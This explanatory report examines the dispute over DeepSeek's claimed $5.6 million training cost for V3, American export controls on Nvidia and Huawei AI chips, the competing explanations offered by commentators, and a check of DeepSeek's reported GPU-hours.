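# The dispute over DeepSeek's training costs and its access to restricted chips

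## DeepSeek, AI chips and the American export rules

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng, who had made his fortune in computer-driven trading, founded it in 2023, and his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for it. The company builds large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and lets anyone download them. In December 2024 it reported that training its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had earlier put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. DeepSeek had also worked under American export controls, which since October 2022 had aimed to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. The dispute that followed is about what the $5.6 million covered, which chips DeepSeek had, and whether the controls were achieving anything.

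High-Flyer supplied DeepSeek with chips as well as money. It had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted them, so DeepSeek began with a computing cluster that few Chinese start-ups could match. In July 2024, Liang told a Chinese interviewer that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, when it raised $7 billion in a first round from backers including Tencent and a state AI fund, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*.

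Specialists noticed DeepSeek in May 2024, when its V2 model set off a price war among Chinese developers. The company released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was built on V3 and trained to reason through a problem step by step before answering, and it rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time. DeepSeek released updates to V3 during the rest of 2025, a preview of V4 in April 2026, and further V4 versions later that year.

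### What training a model takes

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The parameters are random at the start of training. The program predicts each token in a passage, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. A shorter phase then trains the model to follow instructions or, as with R1, to reason at length.

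All of this is arithmetic, and engineers measure it in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single operation, such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the total for a training run at

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

with two of the six operations going to the prediction and four to the correction. V3 has a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which any one token passes through only part of the model. It has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token, and only the active ones count in the formula. Much of the design's economy comes from that.

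A GPU-hour is one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used for training, running for one hour. GPU-hours can be converted to FLOPs if one knows how fast the chip runs in practice. Nvidia's H800, the chip that DeepSeek reports having used for V3, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent of that peak, a respectable rate in a large run, one GPU-hour yields about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOPs. Training a model with 10 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^22 FLOPs, or about 42,000 GPU-hours. A thousand chips would finish in 42 hours and a hundred chips in two and a half weeks, for the same number of GPU-hours, so one cannot tell from a total in GPU-hours how many chips a company owns. The total for the final training run, which produces the released model, also excludes the experiments and failed runs before it.

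Training a large model on only a few chips would take years, and no single chip can hold the model or process all the data alone. Engineers therefore split the work across many chips, which have to exchange results at every step before the next one can start. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that if the links between chips are slow, the chips sit idle while they wait for data. Adding more chips then helps less and less. A chip that computes quickly also loses much of its advantage if it fetches data from memory slowly, especially when a finished model is answering users.

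### The chips in dispute

American rules rate chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The H800's TPP is roughly 990 × 16, or 15,800. The table lists TPP, link speed and memory. The Nvidia figures are the company's own peak values. The figures for Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative, come from *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* and from the product plans in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The 950's TPP is calculated from the speed Huawei announced.

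| Chip | Computing speed (TPP) | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory | When American rules allowed sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 600 | up to 80 GB, 2.0 TB/s | 2020 to August 2022 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 80 GB, 3.4 TB/s | Never freely |
| Nvidia H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 80 GB, 3.4 TB/s | Early 2023 to October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 96 GB, 4.0 TB/s | Early 2024 to April 2025; with a licence from summer 2025 |
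| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 141 GB, 4.8 TB/s | With a licence, since December 2025 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200) | about 36,000 | 1,800 | about 190 GB, 8 TB/s | Never |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 784 | 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s | Chinese product, from early 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 2,000 | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s | Chinese product, from early 2026 |

The H100, H800 and H200 compute at the same speed. The H800 is an H100 with slower links between chips. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the H200 has the same logic die (the silicon that does the computing) as the H100, with more and better memory. The H20 has fast links and ample memory but less than a sixth of the computing speed, so it is decent for running models but poor for training them.

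The Ascend 910C's specifications give it three quarters of the performance of an H100. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that argues for keeping the controls, reports that DeepSeek's own researchers put its actual performance at 60 percent of an H100's. The newer 950PR has a lower TPP than the 910C, but it has faster links and supports the 8-bit and 4-bit number formats that developers increasingly use. A second version, the 950DT, has 144 GB of memory at 4 TB/s, and Epoch AI gives its planned release as the last quarter of 2026.

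### The rules behind the dates

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. In August 2022 the government told Nvidia by letter that the A100 and the new H100 would need a licence for China, and on 7 October 2022 BIS turned the restriction into a general rule. The rule covered a chip only if its total processing performance (TPP) reached 4,800 and its links to other chips ran at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and then the H800, which had slower links but the same computing speed. Chinese companies could buy the H800 without a licence for about seven months of 2023.

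BIS closed that opening in October 2023 by dropping the link test. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own to bring a chip under the rule, which also covered weaker chips if they had enough computing speed per square millimetre of silicon. One of the new thresholds was a TPP of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, came in at 2,368. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025, when the Trump administration began requiring one. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts that three months later the administration reversed itself and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. The administration kept the licence requirement but agreed to grant licences.

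The US has never made a similar allowance for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper (the H-series). President Trump suggested in August 2025 that Nvidia might sell a scaled-down version to China, then changed his mind, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald. In December he settled on the H200 instead. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, which stood to earn billions from looser export rules, had lobbied for them for months. He and the White House adviser David Sacks argued that sales of American chips would give Huawei and others less incentive to catch up.

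On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The bureau had previously reviewed applications for such chips under a "presumption of denial", meaning it normally refused them. The H200 is within the new limits, but the B200 is not. Exporters had to certify that American customers would face no delay, that shipments to China would not exceed half of those to American users, and that the buyer would screen anyone who used the chips over a network. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment.

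BIS approved the export to China of 879,000 H200s and equivalent AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to congressional figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). In July a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). By then the obstacle was largely Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and was rationing imports. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

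On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, adds that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong without Chinese import approval. These figures are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Even at $20,000 a chip, $2.4 billion pays for only 120,000 chips, so either Nvidia booked most of the Hong Kong stock elsewhere or in another quarter, or one of the figures is wrong. The 10,000 or so chips that each company obtained are a better guide to what DeepSeek could have used than the Hong Kong stock, because the H200 was legal to sell but hard to get through most of 2026.

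### Purchase, rental and diversion

A Chinese company can come to use an American chip in several ways, and American law has treated them very differently.

The simplest way to hold a restricted chip lawfully is to have bought it while its sale was legal. Export controls govern exports, re-exports and transfers, but they do not make it an offence to keep a chip or continue using it. High-Flyer could therefore lawfully keep its A100s after August 2022, and DeepSeek could keep any H800s that reached it before the October 2023 rule. Reselling such chips inside China is legally riskier because the rules also cover transfers within a country. Huawei's chips need no American licence to change hands in China, but BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend processors could breach the rules because American technology probably went into making them.

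Remote access, which means using chips in a foreign data centre over a network, was legal for most of the period. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity in this way fell outside the export rules, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). By contrast, exporters have needed a licence since 17 November 2023 to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. Some exporters came to doubt this after May 2025, when the administration stopped enforcing a broader Biden-era scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, that had restated the requirement. BIS confirmed the requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, which CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes.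 A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could therefore rent H100s from a Malaysian owner, but could not buy them without a licence.

That changed on 19 November 2026 with a new BIS rule. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent. That is the combined speed of roughly 760 H200s, far below what a leading model needs, and data centres that work together as one system count as one. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, because BIS sees a risk that chips sold there will end up in China. It is not entirely clear that older rentals are safe,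 because BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies under the rule, calls "contestable".

Diversion has been illegal throughout. The licence requirement still applies when a chip is resold, so a dealer who lawfully buys H100s in Singapore and sends them on to China without a licence breaks American law, as does anyone who knowingly buys or uses the diverted chips. Since 2024, American officials have been investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed for suspected diversion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Whether an H800 or H20 was sold to China legally depends on the date of purchase. BIS has never allowed the sale of Blackwell data-centre chips to China, so one running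 in a mainland data centre almost certainly got there by diversion.

### 27 January 2025

When R1 appeared, the H20 was the best Nvidia chip that a Chinese company could lawfully import. The $5.6 million figure for V3 was already a month old and had drawn little notice outside the field. Then DeepSeek's free app reached the top of Apple's American download chart, and over one weekend the news coverage linked the model, the training cost and the export controls. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then.

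Investors reasoned that if a little-known Chinese company could match the leading American models with so few chips, the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies planned to spend on chips might be a mistake. Others thought that cheaper AI would find more uses and so sell more chips. Both groups accepted DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million, but many people in the industry questioned whether it was the cost of the model or only of its last step. They also asked whether DeepSeek had more chips than it admitted to, or chips it should not have had. These doubts led to a policy argument in Washington, because V3's low cost, if real, would suggest that the export controls had failed, while a reliance on smuggled chips would suggest that nobody had enforced them.

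## Three ways of reading DeepSeek's success

By early February 2025, the debate had narrowed to three explanations of DeepSeek's success: that its engineers had learned to work efficiently because they were short of chips, that the $5.6 million figure was accurate but covered only a small part of the costs, and that DeepSeek had chips it did not disclose. Several of the most prominent people in the debate had a financial or policy interest in it, which matters most for claims that nobody else could check.

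### A shortage that taught efficiency

The case that the controls backfired rests on four premises:

1. V3 and R1 came close to the best American models of their time.
2. DeepSeek trained V3 with a small fraction of the computing that American companies used for comparable models.
3. It used only chips that the controls allowed it to have.
4. Its engineers found their savings because they were short of chips.

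If the first three are true, the controls failed to keep a Chinese company away from the frontier. If the fourth is also true, the controls backfired, because Washington pushed a Chinese competitor into learning something that American companies, with plenty of chips, had less reason to learn.

The comparison with Meta is the most favourable to the second premise. The researcher Nathan Lambert reports in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3 405B, its largest open model, while the main phase of V3's training used about 2.7 million. V3 was also the better model. Most of the saving comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion parameters to process each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, about eleven times as many.

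The fourth premise comes from a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, which described DeepSeek's efficiency as "likely a knock-on effect of U.S. export controls on chips". Some of V3's engineering fits that account well. DeepSeek wrote its own communication software to make up for the H800's slow links, and did part of the training in 8-bit numbers, which gets more arithmetic out of the same chip. An American company could have got a similar result by buying more H100s.

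Some commentators outside the chip industry drew policy conclusions from DeepSeek's success. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, Rinehart (2025), in *AI's Emerging Paradox*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, wrote that DeepSeek had challenged the assumption that progress at the frontier requires computing resources only rich Western companies can afford, though he added that its models "still aren't cheap". Two days later, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that rules meant to impede China's progress "may actually be accelerating it", because Chinese engineers were learning to do more with limited computing power. It added that overly broad controls would cost American companies sales and do little for American leadership.

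Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known critic of the controls, but his argument did not concern the cost of training V3. "All in all, the export control was a failure," he told reporters in Taipei on 21 May 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025) shows that he was attacking the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers, and that his complaint was billions of dollars in lost sales. He also said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent under Biden, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure*.

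A week later, on a call with investors, Huang came closer to the backfire argument. "Export restrictions have spurred China's innovation and scale," he said, in remarks quoted by Fierce Sensors. He said China already had AI and would find the computing power for it with or without American chips. He called the assumption behind American policy, that China could not make AI chips, "clearly wrong", and argued that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition only made them stronger abroad.

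Huang was talking mainly about chipmakers. He argued that the controls give Huawei a protected home market, and that the remedy is to let Nvidia compete for it. Brookings was talking about the engineers who use the chips, and argued that the controls make them use computing power more efficiently. Either argument could be true without the other, and V3's training cost is evidence only for the Brookings one. The quality and number of Huawei's chips would be better evidence for Huang's.

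Nvidia has a clear interest in the dispute. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports that the company wrote down $5.5 billion of inventory in April 2025, after the administration began to require licences. By December 2026, with Congress asking how restricted chips had reached China, Huang put his case more mildly. His written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), argued that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, and that Americans should always get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers.

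### A true figure that covers little

The fullest reply came from Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay of January 2025. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with DeepSeek, and he had called for stricter chip controls a few weeks earlier. Combined with the work of two researchers on computing policy and with Lambert's analysis, his argument has five premises:

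1. The $5.6 million is the price of V3's final training run, and DeepSeek spent far more on the work that led up to it.
2. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls steeply every year, and V3 was roughly where the trend would have put it.
3. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s from before the October 2023 ban.
4. Controls limit what a country can buy from now on, so their effect shows only when its companies need to replace or add to the chips they have.
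5. Better training methods do not make chips less valuable, because a company with more chips can use the same methods to train a stronger model.

If these hold, V3 is poor evidence that the controls failed. Amodei went further and said DeepSeek's releases made the controls even more important than they had been the week before.

Lambert argued for the first premise in the most detail. He thought it "deceptive" to measure a model's cost by the rental cost of the chips in its last training run, because a laboratory tests its ideas in many smaller runs before a large one. For one project, his own team had fine-tuned about a thousand models to find a method they were happy with. Lambert works at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that builds open models and was borrowing DeepSeek's techniques, so any bias he had was probably in DeepSeek's favour.

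Amodei supported the second premise with some arithmetic. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. The American models he compared with V3 were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose developers had trained them up to a year earlier, so a new model of equal quality should have cost about a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be somewhat weaker than they were, by an amount worth another factor of two:

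4 (a year's progress) × 2 (lower quality) = 8

If V3 had followed the trend, it would have cost about an eighth as much as the American models. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, which is consistent with eight times $5.6 million, or about $45 million. He concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

Both inputs come from Amodei. He would not give an exact cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the fourfold rate was his guess. In 2020 his team at OpenAI had published a much lower estimate, 1.68-fold a year, although it left out cheaper hardware and faster software. At that rate, the trend would account for only about a 3.4-fold saving, and V3 would probably have been ahead of the trend. But he accepted DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, which a competitor might have disputed. He concluded that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven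 to ten months older "for a good deal less cost", though the saving was nowhere near the ratios reported in the press.

Lennart Heim, a specialist in computing policy, and Sihao Huang made the argument about timing in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Effective restrictions began only in October 2023, they wrote, because the H800 chips allowed until then performed much like H100s for DeepSeek's purposes. Chinese companies were still running data centres from before that date, with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building new ones with hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang wrote that the test of the restrictions would come when the Chinese centres needed upgrading, or when training a leading model took 100,000 chips.

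They also expected the controls to affect any single training run less than other uses of computing. They estimated that AI companies use 60 to 80 percent of their computing to run finished models for customers. A developer can usually gather enough chips for one training run even when it cannot serve millions of users or produce large amounts of synthetic training data. Neither author was selling chips or models, but Heim studies the governance of AI through computing power, a field that would be less important if chips mattered less.

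On the fifth premise, Heim and Huang distinguish an "access effect" from a "performance effect". Suppose a new method halves the computing needed for a model. A small company can then train a model that only a large one could before, which is the access effect. The large company can use the same method on its bigger cluster to train a better model than it had planned, which is the performance effect. DeepSeek's success was a striking case of the access effect, but it gives no reason to expect the gap between small and large clusters to close. Amodei made the same point when he wrote that American laboratories would soon apply DeepSeek's innovations to models costing billions.

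Nobody in this camp doubted the skill of DeepSeek's engineers, but they disagreed with Brookings about where the efficiency had come from. Heim and Huang suggested that a company may need many chips to learn how to manage with fewer, since it finds savings by trial and error, and DeepSeek had started with High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s. Lambert likewise thought V3 would never have existed without ample spare computing power for experiments. Amodei flatly denied that the export controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations, because he thought DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American labs.

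Amodei supported the controls even though he thought DeepSeek was hardly short of chips. He said they were not designed to stop China getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He argued that it is possible to hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but hard to hide ten or a hundred billion. If China could not get millions of chips, he thought, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time.

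Others defended the controls more briefly. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*, Ball (2025) argued that R1 did not invalidate the controls but exposed weaknesses in American AI policy. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Heim and Ashley Lin called for smarter controls.

The argument that export controls take time to work can explain away any disappointing result, but only for a while. Almost two years have passed since Heim and Huang wrote, and more than three since the United States banned sales of the H800 to China. If they were right, DeepSeek should by now be visibly short of computing power, and its models should be further behind the best American ones than they were in January 2025.

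### Chips that DeepSeek did not disclose

In January 2025, Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which sells training data to American AI developers. He said in a television interview that month that his "understanding is that DeepSeek has about fifty thousand H100s", and that DeepSeek could not talk about them because they breached the export controls. Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* quotes him most fully. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with DeepSeek, shared a post repeating the claim and appeared to agree with it, according to Asia Business Daily's *China's 'Low-Cost AI' DeepSeek Claims to Have Latest GPU*.

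Wang's remark was short, but others have since filled out the argument:

1. DeepSeek had many more advanced chips than the 2,048 H800s on which it reported training V3.
2. These included banned H100s.
3. DeepSeek had a strong reason to conceal them.
4. Smugglers were moving H100s into China in large enough numbers to supply it.

On this view, V3 and R1 do not show what a Chinese company can achieve under effective export controls, because DeepSeek was not really constrained by them. The proposed remedy is better enforcement, with more inspectors, closer checks on resale, and action against middlemen.

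Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gave the most careful account of the third and fourth premises in testimony to a House committee in April 2025. Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek*, pointed out that by saying it had used H100s, the company would be admitting to something illegal under American law. That gives DeepSeek a motive to lie but is not evidence that the company lied. A company with no H100s would say the same thing as one hiding them, so DeepSeek's statements cannot settle the matter.

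Allen's industry sources told him that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. He also cited reporters at The Information, who had interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. When inspectors were due, some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines. Allen blamed Congress for leaving BIS, the agency responsible for catching smugglers, with "grossly inadequate resources". He thought a model of V3's quality could be trained entirely on H800s, and he did not conclude that DeepSeek had trained V3 on smuggled chips.

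Wang's version is weakest on the type of chip. Amodei had also said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, but he corrected himself in a footnote to his essay, saying the reports were of 50,000 Hopper chips, including H800s and H20s. SemiAnalysis, the best-known source of that total, counted only about a fifth of them as H100s. The distinction matters because 50,000 H100s would mean smuggling on a huge scale, whereas DeepSeek could have bought most of a mixed cluster legally.

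Saleem reports in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek's Breakthrough Is "Fully" Compliant With US Export Restrictions* that Nvidia responded to Wang by calling DeepSeek's work "fully" compliant with the export rules. Almost any other answer would have raised questions about Nvidia's own sales. Wang had an interest too, since his customers competed with DeepSeek. Still, he expected the controls to limit DeepSeek from then on, much as Heim and Huang did.

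The idea that DeepSeek had evaded the controls spread quickly in Washington. At his confirmation hearing as commerce secretary in January 2025, Howard Lutnick told senators that the company had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and found ways around the rules. By the end of 2026 the argument had widened from DeepSeek to Nvidia's sales in general. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, cited reports of chips being diverted to Chinese-owned companies and of Chinese developers remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," he said (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Jensen Huang of putting profit before national security and asked why the government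 had let him do so.

Politicians have their own reasons to prefer this explanation. They can blame enforcement without giving up the policy, and they can usually hold someone else responsible for the failure. Lutnick was criticising a Democratic administration's record, and Warren a Republican one's. Scott's criticism is harder to attribute to party, since his own party's administration was licensing Nvidia's sales in 2026. The same is true of the Republican chairman who, according to *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026), accused Huang of "willful blindness" after 12 hours of questioning in the House.

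Huang had for years expressed certainty that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* contrasts this with his House testimony, in which he often said he did not know or did not recall. In his written statement to the Senate, he said he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". This does not show that DeepSeek had smuggled chips, but it weakens Nvidia's January 2025 assurance as evidence that DeepSeek had none.

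### What DeepSeek itself has said

DeepSeek has made more modest claims about itself than others have. It stated in its V3 technical report that the published cost covered "only the official training" and left out earlier research and experiments. Lambert added this caveat to his article after a reader pointed it out.

Liang's most quoted statement is still his July 2024 remark that chip bans, not money, were the problem. He made it when the Chinese journalist Lily Yu asked whether DeepSeek planned to raise money. All three camps can use the remark, because it fits the idea that scarcity forced DeepSeek to economise, is direct testimony that the controls were hurting, and provides a motive for smuggling.

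Liang also told Yu that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best in the world to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model design and training methods, and another factor of two to learning less from the same data. Heim and Huang cite this as an admission that DeepSeek had a fourfold disadvantage in computing power, but Liang was describing less efficient methods, not a smaller supply of chips. His estimate also counts against the backfire argument, because he thought Chinese developers were still less efficient than their foreign rivals nearly two years after the first controls. He said DeepSeek was working to close the gap.

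The interview gives mixed evidence on whether scarcity drove the innovations. Liang said that DeepSeek studied new model structures to get more capability from limited resources. But he traced multi-head latent attention, a technique that greatly reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, to a young researcher who had looked at how earlier designs evolved and thought of trying an alternative. A team then spent months making it work. Liang called the V2 model, which introduced the technique, "quite ordinary" compared with what was happening daily in the United States.

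Two years later, Liang made much the same complaint about chips to investors, according to leaked minutes of a meeting. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes him as saying, "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," and reports that he attributed the differences in talent and model quality to computing power. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that, according to the minutes, he also said DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote, and Bloomberg had not verified the version posted online, according to Fortune (2026). If the minutes are genuine, Liang was speaking to people whose money he wanted for computing power, so he had good reason to present a lack of it as what held DeepSeek back.

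### Four questions of fact

These explanations overlap more than they appeared to in the public argument. Amodei thought it very likely that DeepSeek had some smuggled chips. Allen saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but none in the claim that developers no longer need huge numbers of advanced chips. People who agreed on how far the controls had slowed China could also differ on whether the slowdown was worth Nvidia's lost sales, so some of the disagreement is not about facts.

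The rest comes down to four questions, which the table sets out with the answers that a consistent supporter of each view would give.

| Question | Shortage taught efficiency | True figure, covering little | Undisclosed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did DeepSeek develop V3 as cheaply as the $5.6 million suggests? | Yes, at a fraction of American costs | No; the figure is right for the final run, but the total was far higher | No; the figure hides the size of its resources |
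| How many advanced chips did it have? | Few by American standards | Tens of thousands | Many more than it disclosed, perhaps 50,000 H100s |
| Did it obtain or use any of them unlawfully? | No | Possibly some, but V3 did not depend on them | Yes, on a large scale |
| Have the controls slowed Chinese AI? | No, and they may have speeded it up | Little by January 2025, and increasingly since | Less than they would have with proper enforcement |

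## What the $5.6 million figure counts, and whether it adds up

DeepSeek published its figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), released with the model. The company added up the GPU-hours for three stages of training and multiplied the total by $2, its assumed hourly rental price for one H800.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
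| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

In pre-training, V3 learned to predict text by training on 14.8 trillion tokens, in passages of about 4,000 tokens. Context extension prepared it for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. That stage used less than 1 percent as many tokens as pre-training but took 4 percent of the GPU-hours, because the model compares each token with the ones before it, which takes more computation per token in a long passage. In post-training, DeepSeek taught V3 to follow instructions, partly with material from a reasoning model in its R1 series.

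Right after giving the total, DeepSeek wrote that the figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers train a version of the model with one component removed or changed to see how much that component contributes. The table also has no entry for salaries, for data, or for training the reasoning model that supplied some of V3's post-training material.

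The $2 hourly price is also an assumption. DeepSeek called the cluster its own, so it probably didn't pay rent for it, and the $5.6 million is an estimate of what the computing was worth. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a price equivalent to about $1.16 an hour, which would reduce V3's cost to $3.2 million. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the cloud company RunPod charged $2.49 to $2.69 an hour for an H100 in April 2026. At those rates, V3 would have cost $6.9 million to $7.5 million. At $4 an hour, it would have cost $11.2 million. The price would have to be about $36 an hour for the run to cost $100 million, so no realistic rental price would raise V3's cost to Altman's figure for GPT-4.

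### How the caveat got lost

Early coverage treated the figure as the cost of the model. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that DeepSeek had trained V3 "at an extraordinarily low cost of $5.6 million". According to Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*, investors then asked how a competitive model could cost about 5 percent of the sums that the American executives Altman and Amodei had quoted for their own models.

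Neither executive had explained what his number covered. Creative Strategies gives the example of 30,000 GPUs at $3 an hour for 50 days, which comes to $108 million, so Altman's "more than" $100 million could have been the cost of GPT-4's final training run alone. The comparison with V3 was fair, apart from GPT-4's age, if he meant only that run, but not if he also counted experiments and staff.

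By the end of January 2025 many people were also applying the figure to R1, the model then in the news. DeepSeek had claimed $5.6 million for a different model, listing the main exclusions in the same paragraph, and had not published any cost for R1. TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market* compared a "claimed $5 million" for R1 with SemiAnalysis's much larger estimate of the company's spending, and concluded from the difference that DeepSeek had misled people.

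DeepSeek wanted people to notice the number. It wrote that its total training costs "amount to only $5.576M" and called them "economical" several times. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he wasn't surprised a Chinese company under export controls would want to show it could do more with less, and that he would probably do the same. DeepSeek's interest in publicizing a low cost is a reason to check the GPU-hours it reported.

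### Checking the GPU-hours

The rule of thumb for training compute, six operations per active parameter per token, gives a total for pre-training:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing by the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported, and then by 3,600 seconds, gives the speed at which each chip must have worked:

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 2.664 million ÷ 3,600 ≈ 340 trillion operations a second

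That is about 35 percent of the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second that NVIDIA lists for this generation of chip, which is typical of a large training run. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* applies the same steps in reverse, starting with FLOP and using speed to estimate how many dollars other developers spent on training.

The duration is plausible as well. With 2,048 chips, 2.664 million GPU-hours take 1,300 hours, or 54 days. V3 has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the later model, and DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024. A 54-day run fits easily between those dates.

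The rule of thumb leaves out the arithmetic of attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another. It also leaves out an extra module that V3 used in training to predict one token further ahead, and the recalculation of some intermediate results to save memory. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek's own engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives a fuller count of 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion by the rule of thumb. Attention accounts for most of the difference. On this count, pre-training took 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and each chip performed 385 trillion operations a second, or 39 percent of its peak.

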